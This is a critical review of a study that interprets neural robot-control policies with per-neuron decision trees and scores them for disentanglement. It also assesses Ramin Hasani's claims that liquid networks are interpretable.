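# Interpreting neural control policies with decision trees: the study by Wang, Xiao, Seyde, Hasani and Rus

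## Hasani's claims about interpretability and the networks they concern

A neural network that controls a robot turns sensor readings into motor commands by rules that nobody has written down. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to recover those rules. They fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to each neuron's activity, then scored the network by how closely each neuron corresponded to a single behaviour. They compared six kinds of small network on simulated tasks that involved holding a pendulum upright, making a two-legged figure run, and keeping a car in its lane from camera images. The neural circuit policy usually scored best. It is a type of liquid network, a family that Ramin Hasani, one of the study's authors, helped to invent. He has argued for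 years that liquid networks are easier to understand than others.

All five authors worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Tsun-Hsuan Wang is the first author, followed by Wei Xiao, Tim Seyde, Hasani and Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Wang and colleagues posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv in October 2022, as *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*. They revised it in November 2023, the same month the paper appeared under its later title at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL). The arXiv listing keeps the old title, so the two can be mistaken for separate studies. In March 2023, between the two versions, Hasani and Rus founded the company Liquid AI with Mathias Lechner and Alexander Amini, so by the time of the conference two of the five authors had a commercial interest in one of the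 designs the study compared.

### Policies, neurons and the ordinary networks

A policy is the function that turns what a robot observes into an action. In the driving task, the observation is a camera image, and the action sets steering and speed. The state consists of the true physical quantities of the robot and its surroundings, such as the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. The simulator has these numbers, but the driving policy gets only the image.

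Here the policy is a neural network, a set of simple units called neurons, each of which combines its inputs into one number. That number, at one time step, is the neuron's response. In a recurrent network some responses feed back in as inputs at the next step, so the action can depend on earlier observations as well as the present one. Four of the six networks in the study are standard designs:

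- A fully connected network links every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next and has no memory of earlier steps.
- A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with a separate memory, and its gates, multipliers between 0 and 1, control what enters, stays in and leaves that memory.
- A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM, with fewer gates and no separate memory.
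- An ODE-RNN is a recurrent network whose internal values keep changing between observations, according to a differential equation.

The other two are liquid networks.

### The liquid neuron and its two descendants

A differential equation gives the speed at which a quantity changes. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-Constant Networks*, described each neuron by such an equation, which they assembled from two old models of nerve cells. One is the leaky integrator, dx/dt = −x/τ + S, where x is the neuron's value and S is the signal coming in. Without a signal, x decays towards zero, and the time constant τ sets how slowly. For the signal they used a model of a synapse, S = f(x, I)(A − x). It pulls x towards a fixed level A, with a strength f that depends on the inputs I and on the present values of the neurons. Substituting this for S and collecting the terms in x gives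 the liquid neuron:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A

The function f appears twice. Inside the bracket it speeds up the decay, and in the last term it drives x towards A. The neuron's effective time constant is therefore τ/(1 + τf), which shrinks as f grows. If τ is 2 seconds, raising f from 0 to 0.5 cuts the time constant from 2 seconds to 1 and moves the value at which x settles from 0 to A/2. "Liquid" means that the neuron's reaction speed varies with its input, even though the trained parameters stay fixed. Because f is bounded, the time constant and x are bounded too.

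Part of the appeal is that τ and A have a physical meaning, which the weights of an ordinary network lack. In their talk *Liquid Neural Networks* on 5 October 2021, Hasani and Rus (2021) presented one neuron in a driving network and showed that its time constant had come to vary with the steering angle, although nobody had built that link in. This is a nice illustration, but it is a single neuron chosen for a talk. The function f is itself a small neural network whose weights come from training, so someone who knows the form of the equation still has to find out what f responds to.

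A neural circuit policy (NCP) is a way of wiring liquid neurons together, modelled on the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 nerve cells. Signals pass through four layers: sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons, which output the action. According to Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, the worm's connections mostly run forward at the two ends of the circuit and loop back in the middle, among interneurons and command neurons. The NCP has its loops in the command layer.

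Most of the possible connections in a neural circuit policy (NCP) are absent. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) trained an NCP for lane keeping with 32 input features, 19 neurons and 253 synapses. A fully wired network would have 969 connections (32 × 19 from the features, plus 19 × 19 among the neurons), so this one had about a quarter of them.

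Liquid neurons are slow to run, because a numerical solver has to advance the equation in many small steps. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks*, replaced the solver with a formula that gives the neuron's value at time t directly. Leaving out the parameters, it reads:

x(t) = σ(−f t) g + [1 − σ(−f t)] h

Here f, g and h are neural networks that take the inputs and the current values, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. When f is positive, the value moves from a mixture of g and h towards h at a rate set by f. The formula approximates the solution to the liquid equation, though Hasani tends to describe it as solving the equation. The parameters τ and A no longer appear in the formula.

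The result is the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC). Wang and colleagues tested it without NCP wiring, so the CfC and the NCP in their study differ in both the neuron equation and the pattern of connections.

### What Hasani has said about interpretability

The earliest version of Hasani's claim concerns small networks. In March 2018, *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, which Lechner wrote with Hasani and Hasani's adviser Radu Grosu, reported policies with "interpretable dynamics at the cell level".

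Two years later, Hasani made interpretability the subject of his doctoral thesis at TU Wien, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020). He concedes that the word has no formal definition, but counts one model as more interpretable than another if people can better understand its internal dynamics, decisions and outputs. He then widens the term to include causality, fairness, robustness, reliability, usability and trust, which makes it much broader than what Wang and colleagues measured. In this wide sense, a controller is more interpretable simply because it copes well with noisy images, though most readers would not understand the word that way.

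In his thesis, Hasani describes small control circuits modelled on the worm as "fully interpretable at the cell-level". He argues that as a network grows, the contribution of any single neuron becomes hard to make out and often irrelevant, because groups of neurons probably carry the knowledge together. The other obstacles he lists include high-dimensional inputs such as images, strong nonlinearity and feedback loops. Keeping a network small and sparsely wired addresses the problem of size, but it does less about nonlinearity and feedback, and liquid networks have a lot of both.

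Hasani's plainest statement about interpretability concerned the 19-neuron driving network. MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* quotes him as saying the team found that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified", which he said is "impossible for larger deep learning models". AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* carried the same remark on 26 October 2020. The cells he meant are the 19 control neurons. A convolutional network, a standard design for processing images, extracts the features these neurons use. Most of the whole system's 75,000 trainable parameters are outside the part Hasani was describing.

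There is little early evidence that liquid networks are more readable than other small networks. Lechner and colleagues reported that their NCP was more interpretable than black-box systems that were orders of magnitude larger, so the advantage could come from size alone. Even when they compared its internal activity with an LSTM's, the NCP had 13 cells and the LSTM had 64. In the 2021 talk, Rus promised models "much more explainable" than deep networks, and Hasani ended by saying that liquid networks add to interpretability, again without separating the effect of the liquid equation from that of the small number of neurons.

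The thesis itself gives some reason for doubt here. In its second half, Hasani develops a method for interpreting each cell of a trained LSTM from its response to a sudden step or a sine wave in the input. If the method works, a recurrent network can be interpreted cell by cell without liquid neurons. A fair test of the second claim would compare small liquid networks with other small networks, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues do.

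Hasani has also extended the claim to large models. In an interview from about January 2025, Info-Tech Research Group's *CEO of Liquid AI Ramin Hasani Says a Worm Is Changing the Future*, he applied the phrase "white box intelligence" to his company's liquid foundation models, which are general-purpose models for text, images and audio with up to billions of parameters. He said their mathematics comes from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots, so an engineer can pause training at any moment, examine each layer as if it were a controller, and redirect the model's behaviour. He said the same tools should help find the root cause when a finished model hallucinates. He called transformers, the usual architecture of large language models, black boxes that researchers can only examine neuron by neuron, in an ad hoc way.

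Hasani offered no worked example or measurement to support this claim. It is also hard to reconcile with his thesis, in which he wrote that understanding of a network's elements drops as its dimensionality rises. He would need a further argument to show that control theory reverses this at billions of parameters, and he did not give one in the interview.

In other interviews, Hasani emphasizes benefits other than interpretability. In McKinsey's *The case for liquid foundation models*, he promises customers "control, certainty, and reliability" and talks mostly about cost and speed, without mentioning interpretability. In July 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence on the Edge*, he named efficiency as the most important use of research on architectures. The podcast's detailed summary of the conversation does not list interpretability as a topic.

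### What Liquid AI's models contain

Liquid AI's current models contain no liquid neurons, so the white-box claim about those neurons does not carry over to them. The *LFM2 Technical Report*, which the company published in November 2025, some months after the white-box interview, describes a design in which most layers are gated short convolutions. Each of these layers multiplies the signal by a gate computed from the input, mixes each token (a word or piece of a word) with the tokens just before it, and multiplies the result by another gate. The remaining sequence layers use grouped-query attention, a memory-saving version of the mechanism central to transformers. The design has no differential equation, time constant or recurrent state.

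Hasani gave the reason in the July 2026 interview. Modern chips are fast because they do many calculations in parallel, but a nonlinear recurrent network has to finish one step before it can begin the next. The closed-form version removes the solver but still computes in sequence. He thought it might reach a million to ten million neurons. So the company set up an automated search over some 50 to 100 candidate building blocks, tested them on real devices, and chose based on the results. The search favored gated convolutions, which he said make up 70 to 80% of the network.

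Hasani says the gate is what remains of the liquid idea, because it lets the input change how a layer treats that same input. The gate is related to the liquid equation, where f does a similar job. But LSTMs and GRUs also have input-dependent gates, and nobody calls them white boxes for that reason.

The models of autumn 2026 continue in the same direction. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), released on 13 October, builds on an LFM2 model and has 24 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active for any one token. A redesigned architecture followed two weeks later. According to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), 13 of the architecture's 24 layers are gated short convolutions, 5 use attention over a sliding window of 256 tokens, and 6 use attention over the whole text. Nearly half the layers now use attention, the mechanism that defines the transformers Hasani had called black boxes.

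## Turning a neuron's activity into readable rules

A reader can learn very little from a long record of one neuron's responses, so Wang and colleagues translate it into statements about the state, such as "the pendulum is above the horizontal and swinging clockwise". They do this after training, one neuron at a time, without changing the network.

### From recorded runs to rules

Wang and colleagues first recorded 100 runs of each trained network, with up to 100 time steps per run for the pendulum and the car and up to 1,000 for the running figure. At every step they stored the observation, the state, the action and the responses of the neurons they wanted to interpret. These were the command neurons in the NCP, the last layer before the output in the fully connected network, and the recurrent units in the other four designs. Each network has 4 such neurons for the pendulum, 10 for the running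 figure and 8 for the car.

Wang and colleagues then fit a decision tree to each neuron to predict its response from the state. A standard fitting program tests thresholds on each state variable, such as "angular velocity at most 0.44", and keeps the split that brings the predictions closest to the recorded responses. It then splits each part in the same way. The goal is a tree T with a small sum of (T(s) − z)² over all recorded steps, where s is the state and z the response. Wang and colleagues allow at most three splits in a row, so a tree has at most eight leaves, or end points. Each leaf must hold at least 10% of the recorded steps, and it predicts their average response.

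Each route from the first question to a leaf is a decision path. Joining the answers along the path with "and" gives a rule, which the paper calls a logic program.

Finding the rule that applies at a given moment with the first tree requires the state, which the driving policy does not see. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second tree to predict the path through the first from the neuron's response alone. Its input is a single number, so it can only divide the number line into intervals and assign a path to each. To interpret a neuron in use, an engineer finds the interval that contains its response and looks up the corresponding rule.

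This last step is the weak point. If two paths produce similar responses, those responses fall into the same interval, and the lookup will be wrong for one of the paths. The second tree can therefore fail even when the first describes the neuron quite well.

### A neuron in the pendulum controller

The state of the pendulum has two parts. The angle, in radians, is 0 when the pendulum stands upright, and the angular velocity is positive when it swings clockwise. For command neuron 3 of the NCP, the first tree has five paths:

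- velocity at most −0.33
- velocity above −0.33 and at most 0.44
- velocity above 0.44, and angle at most −1.31
- velocity above 0.44, and angle above −1.31 and at most 1.44
- velocity above 0.44, and angle above 1.44

Suppose the angle is 0.5 and the velocity 1.0, so the pendulum leans about 29 degrees from upright and is falling further. The tree first tests whether the velocity is at most 0.44, which it isn't. It then tests whether the angle is at most −1.31, which it isn't, and finally whether the angle is at most 1.44, which it is. This leads to the fourth rule, which Wang and colleagues label "upright".

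The label is more specific than the rule, which covers angles from 75 degrees on one side to 83 degrees on the other. The rule also applies at an angle of −0.5 with the same velocity, when the pendulum is rising towards the top. A controller needs to distinguish these two cases, but neuron 3 does not, according to its tree.

Among the other neurons, neuron 0 separates velocities above and below 0.33, neuron 1 has its own rule for angles above 0.27, and neuron 2 separates out velocities above 4.80. Joining all four neurons' rules for the example gives a velocity between 0.44 and 4.80 and an angle between 0.27 and 1.44, which fairly describes a pendulum falling away from upright. The joined rules still don't give the torque, because the trees predict the neurons' responses and the action depends on how the motor neuron combines them.

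### Whether the rules are true of the network

A readable rule can be false. To check, Wang and colleagues take the rule that the second tree infers from a neuron's response and compare it with the true state. Decision path accuracy is the share of the rule's thresholds that hold, averaged over time steps and neurons. Logic conflict measures how often the rules of different neurons contradict each other. These are the scores that Wang and colleagues report:

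| Network | Accuracy, pendulum | Accuracy, locomotion | Accuracy, driving | Conflict, pendulum | Conflict, locomotion | Conflict, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GRU | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| LSTM | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| CfC | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
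| NCP | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The NCP has the highest accuracy on the pendulum and in locomotion, and the second highest, after the GRU, in driving. On the pendulum, it scored between 0.43 and 0.47 across the tree settings that Wang and colleagues tried, while the other networks scored between 0.22 and 0.37.

The absolute scores are strangely low. Guessing at random at each question in the tree would get half the thresholds right on average, because one of the two answers is always true. On the pendulum, all six networks score below 0.5, and five score 0.30 or less. A trained classifier should not do worse than random guessing, especially on the runs that supplied the data for the first tree.

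One possible explanation is that the paper's formula counts a threshold as correct only when the state variable is less than or equal to it, though many rules contain "greater than" conditions. In the pendulum example, the state satisfies all three conditions of the fourth rule, but two of them are "greater than", so the formula as printed would give the rule one third. The printed formula may just be shorthand, since the text describes the measure as checking whether the state complies with the rule. If the code follows the formula literally, the scores are too low, and a network's score depends partly on which way its paths happen to branch. Either way, 0.47 doesn't mean that the rules are true 47% of the time, and I would put little weight on small differences between networks.

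Two inferred rules conflict when they cannot both be true, for example if the second tree maps neuron 0's response to "velocity at most 0.33" and neuron 3's to "velocity above 0.44". Wang and colleagues suggest that a conflict may mean the neurons learned incompatible strategies, or that the interpreter made an error. Whatever the cause, at least one of the inferred rules is false at that moment, because rules traced from the true state all hold in that state and so cannot contradict each other. For the LSTM, the conflict score is 0.51 on the pendulum and 0.45 in driving.

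A low conflict score does not guarantee good rules. The CfC has the lowest score on the pendulum, which Wang and colleagues attribute to heavily overlapping paths. In the rules they list for it, three of the four neurons split at nearly the same angle, just below 0, and no neuron splits on velocity. Rules that all encode the same information will rarely conflict. Stopping a swing is hard without using velocity, so the network very likely uses it somewhere, and these rules probably miss part of what the controller does.

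The first version of the study, *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), reported both measures in its main results tables and said that the NCP's locomotion rules offer "a high degree of reliability". An accuracy of 0.59 is weak support for that claim. The 2023 version has both measures in an appendix, so its main text shows how short and well separated the rules are but gives no figure for how often they hold.

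### Removing neurons from the driving network

Wang and colleagues also tested the rules by using them to predict the effect of removing a neuron. They did this with one NCP trained for driving, which has eight command neurons. Its performance score is the share of the route the car covers without a crash, and the intact network scores 1.00.

Wang and colleagues expected neurons 3, 4 and 7 to matter little. The rules for neurons 3 and 4 mostly concern the car's speed, which is of limited use for staying in the lane, and neuron 7's tree has no splits. The score was 1.00 without neuron 3, 0.97 without neuron 4 and 1.00 without neuron 7. Removing any of the other five cut it to between 0.03 and 0.29. Neuron 1 has the simplest of those five trees, with a single test of the angle between the car's heading and the lane, and without that neuron the car covered only 7% of the route.

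This is the best evidence in the study that the rules reflect what neurons do, because the test changes the network instead of just observing it. Three neurons picked at random from the eight would have a 1 in 56 chance of being the harmless three. But the test covers only one trained network, and it shows that the trees pick out roughly the right variables, not that their thresholds are right. The score also counts only crashes. The policy controls speed as well as steering, so removing a speed neuron could make the car drive at odd speeds without lowering the score.

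### The neuron tied to tripping and flipping

The state of the running figure, HalfCheetah, consists of 17 positions, angles and velocities. Wang and colleagues single out two command neurons of the NCP. Neuron 7 follows the gait, and its tree uses the angle of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin to separate the phase on the ground from the phase in the air.

Neuron 3 is more interesting for safety because Wang and colleagues link two branches of its tree to failures. Branch 6A is associated with touching down too early, which trips the figure, and branch 6B with flipping forward. The 2022 version proposes watching this neuron to detect failures. For example, branch 6B corresponds to a response of −0.914 or lower, so a monitor would need only the neuron's response to detect it.

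To support the link, they compared the reward for forward progress over the next four time steps, depending on whether a branch was active:

| Condition | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6A active (early touchdown) | 5.405 | 5.414 | 6.048 | 6.730 |
| 6A not active | 6.235 | 6.233 | 6.031 | 5.813 |
| 6B active (forward flip) | 7.145 | 6.431 | 5.392 | 4.998 |
| 6B not active | 5.360 | 5.794 | 6.425 | 6.664 |

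One step after 6A, the reward is 13% lower than otherwise, which Wang and colleagues explain by the foot braking the body. After 6B, the reward is 33% higher at first but 25% lower by the fourth step. They attribute this to a flip, which throws the body forward and then leaves it badly placed to continue.

However, how often the branches were active can be calculated from the same figures, and the result does not fit an explanation based on failures. Let p be the share of steps with 6A active. The average reward over all steps, one step later, is then 5.405p + 6.235(1 − p). The two 6B rows, weighted by 6B's own share, must give the same average, and the averages must also match two, three and four steps later. All four conditions hold if 6A is active in about 24% of steps and 6B in about 38%, which gives an overall average of 6.03 each time.

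The figure runs well, which it could not do if it were tripping or flipping in 62% of its steps. The branches are more likely ordinary phases of the stride, in which forward speed normally rises and falls. The reward after 6A fits this reading, since by the fourth step it is 16% higher than otherwise, which would be unexpected after a trip. Real trips may well happen during these phases, but an alarm triggered whenever 6B was active would sound in more than a third of the steps of a normal run. To show that neuron 3 detects failures, Wang and colleagues would have to count actual falls and check how often the neuron's activity predicted them, and they do not report such a count.

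### Limits of the method, and trees that replace the network

Wang and colleagues name two limits of their method. First, each rule describes a single time step, but a recurrent network's responses also depend on earlier observations. The researchers suggest extending the method with temporal logic or trees that handle sequences. Second, people choose the state variables in advance, and these may not capture what the policy has learned. The driving trees can use six variables, including speed, position in the lane and road curvature. If a neuron responded to shadows on the road, its tree could only show whichever of the six happened to vary with the shadows.

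A more radical alternative is to let a tree control the robot. The rules are then the policy itself, so there is no need to check whether they describe it accurately. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this with a method called VIPER, in which a trained neural policy acts as teacher. The tree controls the system, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reached, and a new tree learns from all the examples so far. States where a wrong action would do more harm get more weight.

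The resulting trees performed as well as their teachers on the video game Pong, on a toy version of it, and on cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Bastani and colleagues could also prove properties of the trees. In the toy game, their check first found a case in which the tree lost. After they lengthened the paddle slightly, they could prove that the tree never loses.

VIPER still needs a neural network to learn from. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) train the tree directly by reinforcement learning. Each question concerns one variable, and each leaf holds a short linear formula for the action, so the tree can output a steering angle as well as a choice between left and right. On six control tasks, these trees matched or outperformed the comparison methods, with gains of up to 33% in driving,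 and used 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the neural networks. In a user study, 34 participants rated the trees as easier to simulate and more interpretable than neural networks.

Paleja and colleagues object to explaining a network after the fact, because nothing guarantees that the explanation is accurate. The objection applies to rules inferred from a neuron's response, and the conflict scores show that such rules are sometimes false.

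Replacing the network with a tree also has drawbacks. The tree needs the state as its input. Bastani and colleagues gave theirs the positions and speeds in Pong rather than the pixels, and a car with only a camera would first need another system, most likely a neural network, to extract such quantities. Exact rules can also be too long to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace which of VIPER's rules led to an action, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. Bastani and colleagues describe their trees as relatively small, meaning fewer than 1,000 nodes, while the tree for neuron 3 of the pendulum controller has nine.

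## Scoring a network for interpretability

To compare six networks, Wang and colleagues compute three disentanglement scores, which measure how closely each neuron corresponds to a single behaviour, and three simpler measures of how much a reader has to take in. They then check whether the two sets rank the networks in a similar order. If so, they argue, disentanglement is a reasonable measure of interpretability.

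### What counts as a behaviour

Disentanglement scores come from research on image models, where researchers often know the shape, colour and viewing angle in every image. They can therefore check whether a neuron responds to only one of these factors. They cannot check a robot's controller this way, because nobody knows in advance which strategies it will learn.

Wang and colleagues instead pool the decision paths from all of a network's trees and treat each path as a behaviour, which is active whenever the state satisfies the path's rule. The NCP trained for driving has 33 paths and therefore 33 behaviours.

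This is practical, but it gives every network its own list of behaviours. Image models can all be scored against the same factors, while a controller with simple trees is scored against a few simple behaviours and one with complicated trees against many complicated ones. The behaviours are also derived from the same neurons that are then matched against them. A high score therefore can't show that a network has found the real structure of the task, although Wang and colleagues present the scores as a test of that.

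### Neuron-response variance

The simplest score measures how steady a neuron's response is while one behaviour is active:

variance score = average over neurons i of [average over paths k of Var(zᵢ / Zᵢ) while path k is active]

Here zᵢ is the response of neuron i, and Zᵢ scales it by the neuron's range. In practice, Wang and colleagues sort the responses into N bins and divide the bin number by N. A lower variance is better. If a path is active at three time steps and the scaled responses are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the variance is 0.007. If they are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the variance is 0.107, and the neuron's response is a poor guide to that behaviour.

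Fitting the tree already makes this spread small, so the score is close to a measure of the error left after fitting. A neuron with eight tight groups of responses would score well, even though its tree links it to eight behaviours.

### The mutual information gap

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a behaviour P is active in a share p of the time steps, its entropy in bits is

H(P) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

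It is 1 bit when p is one half, and 0 when the behaviour is always or never active. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing something else reduces that uncertainty:

I(z; P) = H(P) − H(P | z)

The last term is the uncertainty about P that remains once the response z is known. If P has an entropy of 1 bit and 0.2 bits remain, the neuron carries 0.8 bits of information about P.

For each behaviour, the mutual information gap measures how much more information the most informative neuron carries about it than the second most informative one. A large gap means that one neuron stands out. The score is this difference divided by the behaviour's entropy, averaged over all behaviours.

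Overlapping behaviours complicate this. In the pendulum controller, neuron 0 has a path for velocities above 0.33, and neuron 3 has several for velocities above 0.44. Neuron 3 will carry information about neuron 0's behaviour simply because the two behaviours tend to occur together. Wang and colleagues therefore correct the runner-up's figure for the overlap:

gap for P = [I(z*; P) − max over other neurons j of C(zⱼ, P)] / H(P)

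C(zⱼ, P) = max(0, I(zⱼ; P) − I(P; Pⱼ))

Here z* is the best neuron's response, and Pⱼ is the behaviour that neuron j carries the most information about. Suppose P has an entropy of 1 bit, the best neuron carries 0.8 bits about it, the runner-up carries 0.5, and the overlap between the two behaviours is 0.3. The runner-up's corrected score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Without the correction, the gap would be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

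C is only a lower bound on the exact correction, which has a further term, I(P; Pⱼ | zⱼ), the overlap that remains once neuron j's response is known. If that term were 0.1 in the example, the runner-up would be 0.3 and the gap 0.5. Leaving it out can only make the gap too large. Wang and colleagues say they drop the term because the distribution it requires is usually unavailable. However, their recorded runs contain the response and both behaviours at every step, so they could probably have estimated that distribution by counting.

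Even the exact correction can make two neurons that do the same job look like a clean division of labour. Suppose two identical neurons each carry 0.8 bits about P and less about anything else. The gap between them would be 0 without the correction, but their overlap is the whole 1 bit, so correcting for it cuts the runner-up's score to 0 and raises the gap to 0.8.

### Modularity

The gap takes one behaviour at a time and compares neurons. Modularity takes one neuron at a time and compares behaviours, so it penalizes a neuron that carries information about several of them. Let P* be the behaviour that best matches neuron i, and K the number of behaviours on the network's list:

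modularity of neuron i = 1 − [sum over other behaviours P of C(zᵢ, P)²] / [(K − 1) I(zᵢ; P*)²]

The correction C removes the overlap between P and P*. It matters even for a neuron with a single split, such as neuron 0 of the pendulum controller. Each of its two paths is active exactly when the other is not, so without the correction the neuron would seem to represent two behaviours.

The division by K − 1 makes the score hard to use. Suppose a neuron carries 0.8 bits about its best match, a corrected 0.4 about one other behaviour and nothing about the rest. It scores 0.94 in a network with 5 behaviours and 0.99 in one with 33. Large trees add behaviours, which can raise modularity, but they also make the rules longer to read. All the modularity scores in the study's main comparison lie between 0.90 and 0.99, which makes the networks hard to distinguish.

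### Explanation size and cognitive chunks

The other three figures measure the rules themselves, and lower is better for each. Vertical size is the number of decision paths per neuron, horizontal size is the average number of conditions in a path, and cognitive chunks are the distinct state variables in a neuron's tree. Neuron 3 of the pendulum controller has a vertical size of 5, a horizontal size of 2 and 2 cognitive chunks.

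Size is a common stand-in for complexity. A catalogue of evaluation methods from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists depth, number of nodes and number of leaves as ways to measure a tree. The number of leaves equals the number of paths.

Tree size also depends on the fitting procedure. The program prunes branches that reduce the squared error by too little, with a threshold of 0.003 for the pendulum and the car and 0.001 for the running figure. The squared error depends on the scale of the response, so the tree for a neuron whose response varies over a narrow range loses more branches than the tree for one that varies widely, even if both neurons follow the state equally closely. At a threshold of 0.003, the tree keeps no splits if the response has a standard deviation below about 0.05. Unless Wang and colleagues rescaled the responses before fitting, some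 designs may have shorter rules only because their neurons' responses vary less.

Wang and colleagues justify size and chunks as measures of interpretability by citing experiments from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Lage's team recruited 900 people online and gave them rules for feeding or treating imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a system's recommendation, check a given one, or work out whether changing one input would make a difference.

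Cognitive chunks slowed people down most, by about 6 seconds for each additional chunk, compared with about 2 seconds for each additional term in a rule's output and about 1 second for each additional line of rules. Repeating terms had no significant effect. People also rated the tasks as harder when there were more chunks, lines or output terms. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because people were told to put accuracy ahead of speed.

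Wang and colleagues summarize this by saying that response time and satisfaction are "highly correlated" with explanation size and cognitive chunks. The direction is right, but the wording is too strong, because after correction for multiple tests, size had a significant effect on response time in only one of the two settings (food and medicine). Lage and colleagues also warn that satisfaction may simply reflect speed, since online workers who finish sooner earn more per hour. They report in the conference version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), that the practice questions screened out over half of the participants.

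A bigger problem is that the two studies use the same words for different things:

| Term | Lage and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical size | Lines in a set of rules | Decision paths per neuron |
| Horizontal size | Terms in a rule's output | Conditions in a path |
| Cognitive chunk | A newly defined combination of inputs | A state variable |

Only vertical size carries over fairly directly to trees, and it had the smallest effect per unit. Removing one path would save a reader about a second. Lage and colleagues varied the length of outputs because people could scan the inputs quickly, but a path's conditions are all inputs, so the result for length applies less directly to paths. Angular velocity is also an ordinary input, not a new concept built from others, so the 6 seconds per chunk are a poor guide to how hard it is to read a tree with one more variable.

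### How well the scores agree

Wang and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation to compare disentanglement with explanation size. The correlation is 1 if the networks fall in the same order on both measures, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. They adjust the signs so that a positive correlation always means that better disentanglement goes with smaller explanations.

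| Task and measure | Variance | Gap | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, vertical size | −0.15 | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Pendulum, horizontal size | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Pendulum, chunks | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Locomotion, vertical size | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Locomotion, horizontal size | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Locomotion, chunks | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Driving, vertical size | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
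| Driving, horizontal size | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Driving, chunks | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The gap has the highest correlation in eight of the nine rows. Variance has a higher correlation only for vertical size in locomotion. Variance shows almost no relation to explanation size on the pendulum, and modularity is weak throughout.

The highest figures, for driving, rest on only six networks. By the gap, their order from best to worst is NCP, LSTM, GRU, ODE-RNN, CfC, fully connected. By horizontal size it is GRU, NCP, LSTM, ODE-RNN, fully connected, CfC. The squared differences between each network's two ranks sum to 8, which gives

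1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) = 0.771

Six networks can be ranked in 720 orders, and 74 of those would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.10, so the result is suggestive at best. Ranking the networks by chunks gives the same order as ranking them by horizontal size, so the second correlation of 0.77 is not additional evidence.

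Wang and colleagues trained five networks of each of the six designs for the pendulum and locomotion. They report correlations of 0.43 and 0.42 between the gap and vertical size, probably calculated from the 30 individual networks. Ranking the designs by their published averages gives correlations of only about 0.17 and 0.03. The NCP comes first on both measures in these averages, and without it the correlations fall to −0.46 and −0.70. The negative figures may be noise, because the other five designs differ little in size. Still, the averages for these two tasks show no link between the gap and vertical size beyond the NCP's first place.

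Wang and colleagues also suggest that agreement improves as tasks become more complex. Three tasks, one of them with a single network per design, are too few to establish that.

### Two measures from the same trees

Some agreement between the scores is expected because they all come from the same trees, which determine the size of the explanation and supply the behaviours used to calculate the gap.

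Wang and colleagues repeated the pendulum analysis with different tree settings to see whether the scores were stable, and their results show the effect. When they raised the pruning threshold from 0.003 to 0.01, the gap rose for all six designs, from 0.29 to 0.36 for the CfC but by only 0.001 for the NCP. The networks were the same in both cases, so harder pruning of the trees, which can only shorten the rules, also improves the gap.

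By contrast, when Wang and colleagues required each leaf to hold at least 20% of the steps instead of 1%, the fully connected network's variance score rose from 0.015 to 0.033, because broader groups contain more varied responses. This may partly explain why variance agrees less well with explanation size.

The agreement could still be partly real, since a neuron that responds to one simple thing should have both a small tree and a large gap. But scores from the same trees can't distinguish real agreement from an effect of the fitting procedure.

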